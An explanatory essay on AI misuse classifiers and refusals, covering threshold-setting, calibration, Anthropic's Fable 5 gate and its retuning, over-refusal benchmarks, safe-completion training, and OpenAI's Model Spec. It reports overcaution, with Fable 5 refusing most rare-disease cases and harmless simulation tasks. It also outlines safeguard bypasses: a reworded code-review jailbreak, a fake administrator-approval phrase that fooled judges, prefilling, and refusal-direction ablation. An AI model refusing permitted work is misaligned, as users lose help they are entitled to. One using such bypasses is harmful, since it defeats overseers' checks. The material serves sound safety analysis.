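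Anthropic has since drafted a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It would rate each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but today it would rate zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

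## Where to set the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the gate acts. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false blocks. The best threshold depends on how much harm each type of error does and how common harmful requests are.

### Pricing the two errors

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of answering a harmful request, and $C_{\text{block}}$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Answering has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{block}}$. Blocking is therefore better when

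$$p > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss does 10,000 units of harm and a false block does 10, the gate should block whenever *p*, the probability that a request is harmful, exceeds 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. It should therefore block even a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

The rule is much less useful when a miss would be catastrophic. If a miss cost a billion, the threshold would be one in 100 million. No classifier can measure probabilities that small, so the developer would have to block the whole subject. Anthropic gave a similar reason for blocking almost all biology when it launched Claude Fable 5. It expected many false blocks but thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

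$C_{\text{miss}}$ should include only the harm an answer adds beyond the harm the user could have done without it. It rises as a model becomes more capable and falls when another company releases an equally capable model with weaker gates.

The rule also needs a real probability, which a classifier's score may not be. Developers usually train classifiers on data with a far higher share of harmful examples than real traffic. Suppose half the training examples were harmful and the classifier scores a request at 90%. If that score is accurate for the training data, requests like this one are nine times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. But if only one in 10,000 real requests is harmful, the probability that this one is harmful is about 9 in 10,000, or 0.09%. With the costs above, that is just too low to justify a block.

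### A third option between answering and blocking

Chow's 1970 rule lets a classifier abstain, which statisticians call the *reject option*. For a gate, the equivalent is often a fallback to a weaker model. Here are some invented costs for the three choices:

| Choice | Cost if the request is harmful | Cost if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 10,000 | 0 |
| Fall back | 500 | 1 |
| Block | 0 | 10 |

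The expected losses are $10{,}000p$ for answering, $500p + (1-p)$ for falling back, and $10(1-p)$ for blocking. Answering and falling back have equal expected losses when *p* is 1/9,501, or about 0.01%. Falling back and blocking have equal expected losses when *p* is 9/509, or about 1.8%. So the system should answer when *p* is below 0.01%, block when it is above 1.8%, and fall back in between.

At a probability of 0.1%, answering and blocking each have an expected loss of about 10, while falling back has an expected loss of about 1.5. With a fallback available, the gate therefore starts falling back at about a tenth of the old threshold and doesn't refuse outright until about 18 times the old threshold.

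These benefits depend on the fallback model being both much less dangerous and nearly as useful. If the loss from a harmful request sent to the fallback model were 5,000 instead of 500, falling back would be the best choice only when the probability that a request is harmful is between about 0.02% and 0.18%. If harmless users found the fallback model's answer as bad as a refusal, falling back would never be better than blocking.

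### Why most stops can be wrong

Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and a gate catches 95 of them but also blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. That is about 500 false blocks, so only 95 of the gate's 595 stops, or 16%, are correct. If only ten of the million exchanges were harmful, a gate with the same error rates would be correct in about 2% of its stops.

This can still be a very good gate. With the costs above and no fallback, the 500 false blocks cost 5,000 and the 95 catches save 950,000. A developer deciding whether to lower the threshold should look only at the additional stops. If a lower threshold would catch two more harmful requests and block 1,500 more harmless ones, it would save 20,000 and cost 15,000. The change would be worthwhile, even though only about one in 750 of the new stops would be right. It would not be worthwhile if it blocked 3,000 more harmless requests,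 because those would cost 30,000.

The 16% figure matters more if a stop has further consequences. If every stop also suspended the user's account, roughly five in six suspensions would be mistakes. It makes sense to require much stronger evidence for a suspension than for a block.

Harmful requests are also rarer among some users than others. When one request in 10,000 was harmful, the earlier request with a 90% score had a 0.09% chance of being harmful, which calls for a fallback according to the table. If only one request in a million from verified vaccine researchers is harmful, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.0009%, and the system should answer. This supports giving vetted users a different threshold, provided that vetting does make harmful requests that much rarer.

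### Fixing a tolerated miss rate instead

Developers, users and governments are unlikely to agree on how bad a miss is. An alternative is to set the highest tolerable miss rate and then make false blocks as rare as possible. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem for statistical tests in 1933. Their solution is to rank cases by the *likelihood ratio* and block those at the top. The ratio is how many times more common a piece of evidence is among harmful cases than among harmless ones.

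Suppose a gate can distinguish only three kinds of request:

| Kind | Share of harmful requests | Share of harmless requests | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% | 80 |
| B | 15% | 9% | 1.7 |
| C | 5% | 90% | 0.06 |

If the developer tolerates a 20% miss rate, the gate should block only A, which gives a false-block rate of 1%. To reduce the miss rate to 5%, it has to block B as well, which raises the false-block rate to 10%. For a miss rate of 10%, it should block A and a random two-thirds of B, which gives a false-block rate of 7%.

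Ray applies this result to gates on AI agents. For a single decision, no rule, group of classifiers or added software that uses the same information can produce fewer false blocks than the likelihood-ratio rule at the same miss rate. Existing classifiers may not have reached this limit, and better training could bring them closer to it by making better use of the same text. A gate can only go beyond the limit with new information, such as the model's answer or the user's credentials, and even that might not help at the miss rate the developer has chosen.

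The cost rule leads to the same kind of gate. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a 0.1% threshold corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 10, so a gate that can only answer or block should block just A.

Neyman and Pearson's result assumes that blocking one request doesn't change the next, but with an agent it often does. Ray gives an example of two systems that behave identically without a gate and receive the same scores. After a block, one stops safely and the other tries a new forbidden action. No amount of data from ungated runs would reveal this difference, so developers have to test the agent with the gate switched on.

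Ray ran such tests on a small agent, with 949 runs in each condition. Without a gate, planted attacks succeeded in 4.7% of runs and the agent completed 25.4% of its tasks. A strict gate reduced successful attacks to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and task completion fell to 18.0%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of tool calls and left task completion almost unchanged at 24.3%, but attacks succeeded in 3.2% of runs, which was not clearly better than having no gate.

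### Guarantees that blocking everything would meet

*Conformal calibration* is a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate, even if nobody knows how good the classifier is. The developer collects *n* requests known to be harmful, scores them, and finds the highest threshold at which the number missed, *m*, satisfies

$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated miss rate. The added ones allow for the possibility that the next harmful request will be a miss. With 999 examples and a tolerated rate of 5%, the gate may miss up to 49 of them. If future harmful requests resemble the examples, the gate will then miss at most 5% of them on average.

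The guarantee covers only misses. If the classifier is useless, the procedure lowers the threshold until the gate blocks everything, which satisfies the guarantee. The same happens when there are too few examples. With 18 examples, even a threshold that misses none gives a bound of 1/19, or 5.3%, on the miss rate, so the gate can meet a 5% target only by blocking everything.

This seems to be what happened in Ray's test of 23 models used as judges. Ray repeatedly split the test's 35 harmful instructions in two, using one half to set the threshold and the other to check it. With a 5% target, every judge's threshold blocked everything, but the sample was so small that this would have happened however good the judges were. With a 10% target, a gate using the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of harmful instructions but blocked 78% of harmless ones.

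Stricter targets need many more examples. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 harmful requests. If a developer tolerates a 5% risk across an agent's 20-step task, a simple method is to allow 0.25% per step, which needs at least 399 examples. Ray shows that calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing the target.

Attackers are a more basic problem, because they try to send requests that don't resemble the examples. When Ray added to the judges' input a 16-token phrase claiming an administrator's approval, misses at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. Ray proves that calibrating to a stricter target can restore the guarantee, but only if there is a known limit on how much any allowed disguise can increase misses, and that limit is below the tolerated miss rate. Nobody has established such a limit for open-ended requests to a deployed model.

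### The safety margin

Anthropic's *safety margin* deals with the same problem without a guarantee. The margin is a band of probably harmless requests that the gate blocks on purpose. According to Anthropic, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Suppose a harmful request would normally score 3, on a scale where 0 means even odds, and a disguise lowers its score to −1. A gate with a threshold of −2 would still block it, but one with a threshold of 0 would not. However, the lower threshold would also block every harmless request that scores between −2 and 0.

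A margin also changes what an attacker gets from a successful jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get an answer to something inside the margin, from harmful ones, which get an answer the gate is meant to prevent. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the gate probably gets nothing dangerous. Anthropic says it made Fable 5's margin much wider than in any previous launch.

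### Retuning Fable 5

Anthropic admitted in its launch announcement for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. It later explained that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

The export controls followed three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass that prompted them as essentially asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. It argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models.

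Fable 5 nevertheless returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier and more false blocks. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the change prevented little direct harm. But the company had just lost its most capable public model for more than two weeks, and the new classifier probably helped get it back. For a developer, the consequences of a miss include how a government might respond, and these can be serious even when the answer itself does little damage.

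The next two changes reduced false blocks. In August, Anthropic reported that an update had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. The new classifier also distinguished harmless from dual-use questions more accurately, so the update changed more than the threshold. Anthropic checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't publish miss rates from before and after, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from better accuracy and how much from accepting more risk.

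Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity gate made 60% fewer false blocks. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though it still may not write programs that exploit them. The bypass in June had got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, a task that Fable 5.1 is now allowed to do. Requests to test a system's security by simulated attack, or to search compiled programs for flaws, still go to an Opus model.

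The 60% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic uses "false positive" in two ways. In August, it applied the term to low-risk requests inside the safety margin. In Fable 5.1's system card, it defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block, which seems to leave out harmless requests that the gate blocks on purpose. According to the same document, Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable at cyberattacks. The cybersecurity gate should also intervene about 60% less often per Claude Code session than Fable 5's previous gate did. This figure is more useful to users because it counts every intervention. Even so, the gate is more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

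### What the false blocks cost

The most detailed evidence against Fable 5's original settings comes from medicine. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested the model before the August update. It refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 20.0% of questions about published biomedical research, and 99.4% of 1,122 rare-disease cases. Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% on any of these tests.

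Difficulty doesn't explain the refusals. Fable 5 failed to correctly answer 258 of the licensing-exam questions, mostly because it refused, and the other three models all answered 215 of those correctly. On this exam, it mainly refused questions about basic science, such as how drugs and antibodies work, which is consistent with a gate that reacts to the subject of a question. Among the rare diseases, severe metabolic disorders in children were especially likely to trigger the gate. But the gate was inconsistent even for a single disease. Of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, Fable 5 answered two and refused one. When the researchers reworded the prompt to remove any mention of a clinical decision system, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused before.

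In Anthropic's own apps, Opus would have answered these questions. The researchers called Fable 5 directly through its API, and none of the study's 1,945 refusals led to a fallback. A developer whose software had no fallback would have received no answer. A user who got the fallback would have lost very little accuracy, because Opus 4.8 was right 95.0% of the time on the licensing exam, compared with 96.6% for Fable 5 on the questions it answered.

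The loss on rare diseases may be larger even with a fallback. Opus 4.8 ranked the correct disease first in 27.4% of cases, compared with 39.4% for Fable 5 in the 104 cases it answered after the rewording, though these may have been easier than the rest. Clinicians could have missed useful suggestions, but the study did not follow any patients, so it cannot show that anyone was harmed.

Security workers made a similar complaint. One critic quoted by SecurityBrief said terms central to routine defence, such as "impact analysis" and "CVE" (the standard label for a publicly known flaw), frequently triggered the fallback. The critic contrasted this with a false-block rate of roughly 5% reported by Anthropic. Anthropic's figure is the share of all sessions with any fallback, correct or not, so the two observations are compatible. If 4% of sessions concerned security or biology and all of them triggered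 the gate, the overall rate would still be below 5%, but people in those fields would find the model almost unusable for their work.

Anthropic replies that it expected the frustration and chose a broad gate so that everyone else could use the model sooner. It points out that state weapons programmes might use Fable 5, and that skilled attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also says that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal. This is a reasonable defence of releasing the model with a broad gate instead of withholding it, since biologists could still use the older models, but it is weaker as a defence of how broad the gate was. Anthropic removed about 85% of biology fallbacks within two months, largely by describing harmless uses more carefully, which suggests that much of the frustration came from launching quickly and was not necessary for safety.

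### Over-refusal in different companies' models

Researchers once measured needless refusals mostly with harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. These tests are now too easy to show differences between the leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, and found that the classic collections were close to saturated.

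Specialist tests still find large differences. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses prompts about biological research, including a harmless group. *BioFirewall* (2026) had models screen biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. In Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026), in *GlobeBench*, models had to predict how software, games and other simulated environments would respond to an action. The table gives refusal rates on the harmless material in these three tests, along with the medical results:

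| Harmless material | Published in 2026 | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Biological research prompts | May | Claude Opus 4.7: 91.7%; Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro: under 2% |
| Medical licensing questions | July | Claude Fable 5: 17.4%; Claude Opus 4.8: 0.4%; GPT-5: 0% |
| Rare-disease cases | July | Claude Fable 5: 99.4%; Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5: 0% |
| Biological sequences | August | Claude Sonnet 5: 37%; Claude Opus 4.8: 18%; Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4-flash: 0% |
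| Simulated environments | October | Claude Fable 5: 80.2%; Claude Opus 5: 64.0%; Claude Opus 5.5: 41.4%; Claude Fable 5.1: 40.9%; 16 other models: 0% |

Almost all the refusals came from Anthropic's models. The simulation results are the most surprising, because the tasks included games, mathematics and ordinary office software. Saban and colleagues attribute nearly all of these refusals to Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards. The 16 models without such refusals included GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 refused about half as many of the same tasks as Fable 5, which provides an outside check on Anthropic's retuning.

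A low rate in this table doesn't show that a company has chosen a good threshold. A model with no gate would refuse nothing, and DeepSeek R1 refused none of the prompts in *RefusalBench*, including the borderline ones. The rates can also depend heavily on how the test frames its prompts. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate for the whole test rose from 0.6% to 86.7% under one alternative framing. The harmless group contained only 12 prompts, each repeated five times, so its 91.7% figure could be quite different with other prompts.

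The sequence-screening test allows a fairer comparison because it reports refusal rates for both toxin stand-ins and harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 71% of the stand-ins and 18% of the harmless sequences, while Sonnet 5 refused 57% and 37%. The models' job was to find dangerous sequences so that someone could stop them, and any refusal left a sequence unscreened. If the aim had been to refuse the toxins, Opus 4.8 would have been better on both counts, regardless of whether accepting a toxin or refusing a harmless sequence was the worse error.

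### Holding back a model when no threshold is good enough

Choosing a threshold assumes that at least one is acceptable. If every threshold is either so low that the model is useless for too many people or so high that it allows too much harm, the developer has to improve the gate or withhold the model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a decision of this kind on 30 November 2026 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

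In June, Anthropic had made the opposite choice and released Fable 5 with a gate it knew was too broad. The cost rule is one explanation for the change. As models become more capable, a miss does more harm, so the same classifier needs a lower threshold and produces more false blocks. At some point, the false blocks would remove most of the benefit of releasing the model. Amodei didn't say in his statement whether the classifiers were missing too much, blocking too much, or both, and he gave no error rates that outsiders could use to judge when the classifiers had become good enough.

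## Refusals made by the model itself

A model's own refusals come from the same network that writes its answers, so an operator can't adjust them by moving a threshold, as they can with a classifier gate. To change them, a developer has to retrain the network or rewrite its instructions.

After its initial training, a model only continues text, and it may continue a request for a poison recipe as readily as one for a bread recipe. Developers teach it to refuse some requests in a later stage called *post-training*. They train it on instructions paired with good answers, some of which are refusals, then reward or penalise answers that it writes itself. Companies rarely publish these training examples, so *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) searched public post-training datasets for refusals and labelled over 8,600 examples.

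The 2024 paper "Cannot or Should Not?" sorts refusals into 16 categories in two groups. "Should not" refusals are for requests that a policy forbids. "Cannot" refusals are for requests the model is unable to meet, such as a question that leaves out essential information. If a model begins both kinds with "I can't help with that", a vaccine researcher whose question is refused won't know whether to add detail or give up.

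Von Recum and colleagues distinguish between recognising a refusal, which requires reading the answer, and predicting from the prompt alone whether the model should refuse. Post-training implicitly teaches the second task. It isn't always clear whether an answer is a refusal, because many answers decline only part of a request. The researchers therefore count an answer as a refusal only if a large enough share of human labellers call it one.

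### One network for answering and refusing

When a model itself refuses, it can use all its other abilities to decide what to refuse and how, whereas a classifier only produces a score. For example, if an office agent receives ten invoices and one has a new account number, it can pay the other nine, hold that one, and explain which detail looked wrong.

When the model itself decides whether to refuse, a misleading prompt can distort that decision as well as the answer. If someone persuades a biology assistant that it is writing a manual for laboratory inspectors, the model will write for inspectors and also judge the request as if an inspector had sent it. A separately trained classifier is less likely to be misled by the same story.

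Trained refusals can be fragile. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open models. Erasing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Anyone who has a model's weights can do this. A separate gate is no better here, since a person running the weights can leave it out.

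### The same request in two wordings

Until 2025, OpenAI mostly trained its models on a comply-or-refuse rule, in which the model judges the request and then either answers fully or declines. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule's weakness with a user who asks for the current, battery, wiring and misfire probability for setting off small pyrotechnic charges from a distance. OpenAI's shorter account of the work, also titled *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, points out that the user could be preparing a Fourth of July display or building explosives.

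OpenAI's o3 model supplied a full calculation and a parts list when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when the user wanted the same quantities and asked to be told "how to light a pyrogen at a distance". The information was equally dangerous both times. The requests differed only in apparent intent, which anyone can change by rewording.

GPT-5, which OpenAI trained by the new method, received the innocent-looking version. It declined to give the component values or the misfire calculation and explained why. It then named the relevant safety standards, advised working under a licensed pyrotechnician, and listed the data to request from the manufacturers. It also offered a circuit template with symbols instead of numbers, which the user could fill in for an engineering review.

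A professional could continue from there, but would have more work left to do than after o3's answer. OpenAI calls the method *safe completion*, but this example is still a refusal, now with some help included. GPT-5's recorded reasoning even includes the conclusion that it must refuse politely.

### How safe completion works

The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers add the relevant safety policy to each prompt, tell a reasoning model to consult it, and record the model's reasoning and answer. Another model removes the unsafe answers. The researchers then train on what is left, but with the policy taken out of the prompt, so that the new model learns to apply the policy from memory. OpenAI had already used this procedure for o1 and o3, where the model chose between complying and refusing. For safe completion it chooses among three responses:

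- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the subject but does not ban it
- a refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives, if the model cannot safely meet even part of the request.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Under the old method, the score depended on whether the model had refused correctly, so a curt refusal could earn full marks. Under safe completion, two other models each give the answer a score from 0 to 1. One scores safety, *s*, which is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite breach, and in between for a borderline or minor one. The other scores helpfulness, *h*. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by offering relevant alternatives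 and a well-reasoned refusal. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here are some invented scores for the fireworks question:

| Answer | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation and parts list | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with standards, data to request and a blank template | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus one borderline figure | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

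The last row shows a weakness of the formula. Yuan and colleagues describe the method as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the policy, but because the scores are multiplied, a large enough gain in helpfulness can make up for a small breach. Giving every breach a zero would prevent this, but it would also remove the incentive to choose a minor breach over a severe one, which is one of the method's main attractions.

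OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity at the same time. The old policy required the model to refuse prompts that sought advice on wrongdoing or closely resembled such requests. The new test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model can therefore answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, but not with instructions.

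### Safe completion compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues tested both kinds of training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each prompt. Their controlled comparison used two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in architecture, training data and general ability as well as in safety training.

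GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts but left it roughly unchanged on harmless and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor. The controlled result is the better guide to the training method's own effect, so a good part of GPT-5's advantage on malicious prompts probably had other causes.

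Helpfulness rose in both comparisons. In the controlled pair, the gain on malicious prompts was more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. A model can gain a point or two on this scale just by refusing more informatively, because a bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2, and concrete alternatives can score 3.

These helpfulness scores cover only answers that the automated grader judged safe, which could favour safe completion. If a refusal-trained model answers a dual-use question in full and the grader marks the answer unsafe, its most useful answer drops out of the average and its curt refusals stay in. A separate test with human reviewers avoided this problem by having them choose the more helpful of two answers. The reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity and did not see OpenAI's policy:

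| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating to the safe-completion model a third less often than to the other model in the controlled pair, and to GPT-5 Thinking half as often as to o3.

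Unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders put 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers in the two most harmful of four classes, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two models in the controlled pair were about equally safe on these prompts, but the one trained with safe completion scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness.

The prompts came from ordinary use of ChatGPT, and no attacker was revising them in response to the model's answers. The study is therefore good evidence that safe completion gives typical users better refusals, but weak evidence that it resists determined jailbreak attempts.

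### Intent still matters

The argument for judging the output is that a model can read its own answer but can only guess at the user's purpose. For some requests, judging the output does make guessing unnecessary. If the policy bars giving anyone the firing-circuit values, the model can treat the professional and the bomb-maker alike.

If a model gives only general principles because it doesn't know who is asking, a vaccine researcher who needs exact conditions for growing a weakened virus won't get them, however good their reasons. A system can fully serve that researcher only if it has some evidence of who they are, such as the credentials in OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes.

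OpenAI's policy also has a rule about the user's intent. If a user writes "I want to blow up this building", the model should refuse, even if the information requested is general enough that the policy would otherwise allow it. The models that assign the rewards receive the prompt as well as the answer, so the user's apparent purpose can affect the score in other cases too.

Judging the answer also fails when the harm depends on context. For example, a fraudster's email giving a customer new bank details contains nothing that an honest one wouldn't, so leaving out detail wouldn't help. Judging the answer doesn't catch a weapons project split into harmless-looking questions either.

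Safe completion works best where danger increases with detail, as it does for explosives and much of biology. In those fields, it replaces a guess about the user with a judgement about how much detail is safe to give. That judgement can also be wrong, but rewording the question should affect it less.

### Refusals that protect only the first few words

A language model chooses each word based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. In most refusal training, the example responses decline at the start, so the model learns to refuse before it has written anything but learns much less about what to do after it has already written "Here are the steps".

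In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. In one test, about 96% of the answers that a Llama 2 chat model gave to harmful requests began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Much of the protection came from those opening words, since a version without safety training also usually refused when the researchers forced it to begin with a similar phrase.

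Someone who runs an open model can try to get around a refusal by writing the opening of the model's answer, which is called *prefilling*. Some companies' interfaces have allowed this too. Given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model went on to produce harmful text about half the time. A jailbreak can aim for the same effect by getting the model itself to begin with an agreeable phrase.

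To fix this, Qi and colleagues trained the model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal anywhere in the first hundred tokens. This cut the success rate of the ten-token attack to about 3%, because the model now had examples of refusing after a harmful start, which its earlier training lacked.

Later methods differ mainly in what happens to the bad opening:

- *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, which Yiming Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, trains the model to write a special reset marker when its answer has become unsafe. Software then discards the text so far and the model starts again. Unsafe answers from a Llama 3 model fell from 6.1% to 1.5%.
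- ShengYun Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, start the model's private reasoning with an argument for the wrong response. They reward it for overriding the argument and reaching a safe and helpful answer.
- *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) needs no retraining. It inserts, partway through an answer, the marker that normally opens the model's turn, which prompts the model to judge the text afresh. Models then refused almost every time, even after thousands of tokens of prefilled harmful text.

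The last result suggests that models can often still recognise a harmful answer when they are well into writing it, but that the usual training gives them few chances to act on that recognition. The problem may therefore be simpler to fix than it looks.

A reset needs the same buffering as a halt by a streaming classifier. Changing course during private reasoning does not, because the user has not seen any of the answer yet. None of these methods helps if the model detects no problem in its output because a false story misled it. Anyone with the weights can also disable resets by blocking the reset marker.

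Safe completion might help a little with late failures, since a breach in the last paragraph of an answer lowers the reward as much as one in the first. But during training the model mostly sees answers that it began itself, so it gets little practice at recovering from forced bad openings unless developers add them.

### Ending a conversation

Users can ask again after a refusal, and some do so for hours. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps. Anthropic's examples of what might lead a model to do this were requests for sexual content involving children and attempts to get information for large-scale violence.

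Anthropic allows Claude to end a conversation only if the user explicitly asks, or as a last resort after Claude has tried several times to redirect the user and a productive exchange no longer seems possible. Claude should not end a conversation when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. Leaving then would cut the person off from help the model could still offer, such as a crisis line number.

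After Claude ends a conversation, the user cannot send further messages in it, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The feature is therefore a very weak barrier against misuse, but preventing misuse was not Anthropic's main reason for introducing it. Anthropic presented it as a precaution with little downside in case such conversations are bad for the model itself, and said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status.

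Letting a model end a conversation may have a modest safety benefit, because safeguards can weaken over a long conversation and ending it deprives the user of the accumulated context. But a patient attacker would quickly discover that editing an earlier message restores much of that context.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec says about declining

The *Model Spec* is OpenAI's public description of how it is training its models to behave, but the models do not always follow it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the document. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' published rules, also describes significant gaps.

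An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a section called "Stay in bounds", which was meant to cover every reason for refusing a request, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In the version of 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced it with "Minimize harm", one of five sections organised around values. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026) compares the two versions.

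Whether a user can get an OpenAI model to reverse a refusal depends on the level of the rule behind it. Nothing in a conversation can override a "Root" rule, and only OpenAI can change a "System" rule. Developers can change rules at the next level. Users can override rules at the level below that by asking explicitly, and context alone can override the lowest-level rules, called guidelines. OpenAI wants as many rules as possible at the lowest level, to avoid paternalism.

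Under the new version, a flat refusal is sometimes a mistake. In one example, a user who earlier asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse asks it to order a lava cake. Ordering it straight away would ignore the earlier request, and firmly refusing would give that request too much weight. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would like to wait a little before deciding.

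For situations that no instruction covers, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to use good judgement while staying faithful to what people intend. It warns against following only the literal words, because a model that does so fails in the cases nobody anticipated, where its abilities would be most useful. It also warns against privately deciding what someone "really" wants, because that takes the decision away from them. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as if they had already changed their mind.

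In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the longer discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions but objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. That complaint seems fair for the cake example. A hard case for refusals would be one where both answering and declining could seriously hurt someone. In the previous year's version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to default to inaction when two Root rules conflict. This rule is clear, but inaction can include withholding urgent medical information.

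The requirement that agents control side effects used to be a Root rule, but a user can now override it. The model still needs explicit and specific permission before it imposes a large burden that the request did not obviously imply. For example, if the office agent could settle every overdue invoice only by emptying the account that pays next week's salaries, the instruction "settle the invoices" would not give it permission to do so.

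Another change is a new Root rule that requires the model to comply when authorised people tell it to pause or abandon a task, or when they correct, replace or shut it down. According to the rule, the model's judgement can be wrong even when it is confident. The model may object through legitimate channels, but it may not hide relevant information or evade monitoring. Mowshowitz notes that it also may not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step. The model can still decline a task based on its own judgement.

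## What the system does after a stop

When a gate stops a vaccine researcher's question about growing a weakened virus, the biology assistant still has to respond. It can refuse and explain why, or pause so the researcher can edit the question. It can also answer only the harmless part, pass the question to a less capable model, or bring in a person.

### Comparing the options

An explained refusal reveals nothing dangerous, but it helps the researcher only if it suggests what to do next. OpenAI advises people whose requests it has blocked to narrow them. It suggests that security workers ask for a defensive result and omit exploit details they don't need, and that biologists focus on safety, prevention or analysis and leave out procedural detail. This advice is of little use to the vaccine researcher, who needs the procedural detail. A more specific explanation would help more, but it would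 also show an attacker what to disguise. OpenAI adds that a notice about an extra check does not by itself mean the user has broken its policies. This caveat seems wise, because most stops can be false blocks even when a gate is good.

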